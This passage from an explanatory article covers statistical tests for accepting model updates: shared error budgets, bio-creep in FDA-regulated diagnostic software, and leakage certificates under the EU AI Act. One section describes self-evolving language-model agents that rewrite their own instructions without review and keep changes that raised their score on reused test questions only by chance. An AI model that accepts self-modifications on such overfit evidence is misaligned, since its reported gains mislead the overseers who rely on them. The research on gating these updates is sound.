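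The test needs fresh data because of the first condition. Suppose the engineers train 20 versions that are all exactly as good as the old one, and each has 100 differing cases on the same set of labelled photographs. The luckiest version will typically win about 59 of them. A bettor who replayed those 100 cases with a stake of 0.2 would turn one dollar into about five through luck alone. On 100 fresh cases, the same version would typically win 50, leaving the bettor with 13 cents.

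Wu and colleagues therefore require the engineers to fix the candidate, the scoring rule and αₖ before seeing any confirmation data. Every test the engineers start uses up its αₖ, even if it fails or they abandon it, and restarting the software must not reset k to 1.

Fresh labels are expensive, so Wu and colleagues also allow repeated random draws from one labelled pool, as long as the engineers fix each candidate before the draws for its test. The guarantee then covers only accuracy on that pool. After many rounds, the accepted versions may have improved on the pool's photographs but not on new ones from the belt.

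They tried this on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. In each of two rounds, they trained three new versions of an image network, picked the best on one set of images and tested it with 25,000 random draws from another. This test used a fixed number of draws instead of a bet. In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the old network on 954, so they installed the candidate. In the second round, the new candidate was 0.43 percentage points better than the installed network on the images used to pick it, but it failed the test because only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only the installed network on 405. On a third set of images, the candidate was 0.04 points better.

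The simulations support a shared budget less clearly. In one, a program adjusted its settings for a numerical calculation in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the program adopted every change that looked better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of runs had at least one false acceptance. With the shared budget, no run had one, but the program needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. Testing each change separately at the 5% level also produced no false acceptances and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the shared budget.

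In other simulations, separate tests wrongly accepted at least one change in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with at most 0.2% with the shared budget. But almost all of the wrongly accepted changes had no effect, so they did no harm. The shared budget also rejected more real improvements. When the best available changes had a win rate of only 55%, it accepted 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for separate tests. Under the shared budget's schedule, the tenth test would accept such a change only 4.6% of the time with up to 512 cases. No test at that level could accept it more than 14.6% of the time.

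Wu and colleagues also prove that, in simulations of this kind, a system with a limited number of cases per test would eventually stop accepting updates. The engineers can postpone this by collecting more labels for later tests. If they start a new budget instead, the lifetime limit no longer holds.

### Agents that modify themselves

Testing an update before installing it matters more when nobody reviews the changes. This is a concern for self-evolving agents, which are language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, tools or code. These agents usually keep a change if it raises their score on a small set of test questions. An agent may apply this rule hundreds of times to the same questions, so it also keeps many changes that raised the score only by chance.

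ZayxShawn measured this with small language models that rewrote their instructions and checked each change on 40 questions. When no large improvement was available, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while the betting test accepted almost none. Between 72% and 100% of the changes the usual rule accepted brought no improvement on a separate set of questions, and the least robust model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

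In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the agent could remove. The betting test accepted its removal and no other change, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. But with a milder instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points, the agent gained 14 points with the betting test and 18 with the usual rule.

ZayxShawn guarantees at most a 5% chance of false acceptance for each candidate, not for the whole run. It tried a correction across rounds but dropped it because the corrected test sometimes missed the real improvement. The test also reuses the same 40 questions in every round, so later candidates can depend on earlier results. The theorem alone therefore doesn't guarantee the low number of false acceptances seen in the experiments.

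*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on Wu and colleagues' gate and adds a correction for feedback, because an agent that changes itself also changes the data used in its next test. Sengupta acknowledges that it is an open question whether the known guarantees hold under this feedback. The live coding tests left out this gate because it took too long to run, so their results don't show how well it works.

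Testing may also limit how far such agents can improve. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that change everything except the underlying language model. They find that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine the highest performance these agents can reach reliably. The plant would face the same limit, because confirming an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. At some point the labels would cost more than the improvement is worth.

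### Small losses that add up

A shared error budget limits wrong decisions, but it doesn't prevent bio-creep, because accuracy can fall under a lenient rule even if every decision is correct. If each update may be one percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces, accuracy can fall by ten points over ten updates.

Feng and colleagues compared rules for approving updates to diagnostic software. They judged the software by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and at most five points worse on the other. The rules differed mainly in which earlier versions they compared the update with.

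In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final version.

| Approval rule | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
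| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | not shown | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing proposals only with the latest version led to bio-creep in the first simulation. After about nine updates, the software was roughly seven points worse on both measures. Comparing them with the first version prevented this, but in the second simulation it allowed the software to lose much of what it had gained. Once the software was far better than the first version, an update could pass even if it was much worse than the current version. Only the rule that compared each proposal with every approved version did well in both simulations.

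That rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any period of 15 rounds. A test's share of the budget becomes available again once the test is more than 15 rounds old. Otherwise, the budget would run down until the rule could hardly approve anything. However, the model improves more slowly under this rule. When each proposal was four points better than the current version, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the simulation under this rule, 77.1% when proposals were compared only with the latest version, and 79.0% when every update was approved.

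Feng and colleagues were responding to a 2019 proposal from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let manufacturers plan software changes in advance. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that such a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer first applies to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

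According to StarFish Medical, a company that designs medical devices, the plan has to compare the modified model with the original and assess the combined effect of all changes. Both requirements help against bio-creep. However, in Feng and colleagues' second simulation, comparing updates only with the original allowed later gains to disappear. The manufacturer sets out the statistical tests and acceptance thresholds in the plan, so a shared error budget depends on what the manufacturer proposes and the FDA accepts. The FDA (2026) is still asking for comments on how to evaluate devices based on generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards.

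### Checking that an update stays within its scope

The EU's AI Act also makes it easier to introduce changes that the developer declared in advance. It then matters whether an update changed only what was declared. For example, the engineers might retrain the classifier to send black plastic trays to the rejects, and the new version might also start rejecting some brown glass. Average accuracy may still rise, so the update could pass the paired test.

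Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a test for such side effects. Before training, the developer declares a region E of inputs where the update may change decisions. The developer also publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint of the declaration, so that nobody can redraw the region later. Leakage is the rate of changed decisions outside that region:

leakage = P(old and new decisions differ | input is outside E).

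The test needs no labels because it only compares the decisions of the two models. It issues a certificate once there is enough evidence that the leakage is at most a tolerance ε. If the true leakage is higher than ε, the chance that the test ever issues the certificate is at most α.

Suppose ε = 2%, α = 5%, and the update changes nothing outside E. If the leakage were 2%, each decision would have a 0.98 probability of staying unchanged. A bettor who staked everything on "no change" would therefore multiply the wealth by 1/0.98 each time and reach 20 after 149 inputs, which matches the lower bound that Usama and Qadir derive for any valid test. But this bettor loses everything at the first changed decision. Usama and Qadir's main test instead spreads the initial dollar evenly over all possible leakage rates and needs 451 inputs. If the developer fixes the tolerance in advance, another version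 puts half the dollar on zero leakage and the rest on nine rates below 2%, and needs only 172 inputs.

An ordinary confidence bound isn't valid under such continuous checking. In simulations, Usama and Qadir recomputed a standard 95% bound after every five inputs and stopped as soon as the bound fell to 2%. This procedure certified 33% of updates whose true leakage was exactly 2%. Their main test certified 0.05% of these updates, and the version with a fixed tolerance certified 3.3%.

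At the plant, the new classifier could run alongside the old one without controlling the arm. The camera takes 451 photographs in 45 seconds, but the test assumes independent inputs, so the engineers should choose at random from photographs taken over several weeks.

Usama and Qadir measured leakage in language models and often found it to be large. Training one model on medical questions changed 22.1% of its answers to such questions and 9.9% of its answers to others. Accuracy on the other questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, so an accuracy test would have missed the side effects. Another update was meant to move science and technology news into the business category. The model partly learned to prefer answer C to answer D, and its accuracy outside news classification fell by 10.5 points.

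Leakage fell when the training objective included a term penalising differences from the old model's decisions on unlabelled prompts. The prompts had to have the same format as those in deployment. Updates trained this way received certificates for 5% leakage after a few hundred to a few thousand inputs, though one of two models lost part of its small medical gain.

The method works only for outputs with clear decisions, such as multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies, and the method certified no updates.

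Leakage can also accumulate over a series of updates, so Usama and Qadir split α across the updates using the same 6/(π²k²) schedule and add up the certified limits. Ten updates certified at 2% each could together change up to 20% of decisions outside all the declared regions. As with Wu and colleagues' test, each audit needs fresh inputs if its result decides which model comes next.

A certificate doesn't show whether the changes are good. Leakage includes corrected mistakes, and an update can stay within its region yet make every decision there worse, so the engineers would also need to run the paired test.

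### When the inputs change after approval

All of these tests compare the two models on inputs from the time of the test. Suppose the new classifier mislabels 16% of photographs taken through a dusty lens, compared with 20% for the old one, but 6% of those taken through a clean lens, compared with 4%. The engineers test it while the lens is dusty and correctly install it. A week later a worker wipes the lens, which makes the new classifier two percentage points less accurate than the old one. Accepting the update was not an error by the test's definition, so even a test that never made errors would have accepted it.

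Feng and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which each proposed version was worse than the current one on average but better at certain times. The rule with an error budget approved some of these updates because they looked better when tested. The final version had an average specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the first version at the same point. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend using their rules only if the ranking of the models is reasonably stable over time.

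The engineers can reduce the danger by also testing the new classifier on stored clean photographs. If they install it only when it passes both tests, neither test needs a smaller α. In this example, the new classifier would fail the test on clean photographs, and the engineers could keep the old one for use after cleaning. They also need to monitor the error after installation, because stored photographs cover only conditions that have already occurred at the plant.

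Usama and Qadir show that a certificate for leakage still provides a limit under some new conditions. If no kind of input outside the declared region becomes more than three times as common, the share of all inputs with an unintended change can at most triple. There is no such limit for inputs that were absent from the audit, such as the first photographs under a new lamp.
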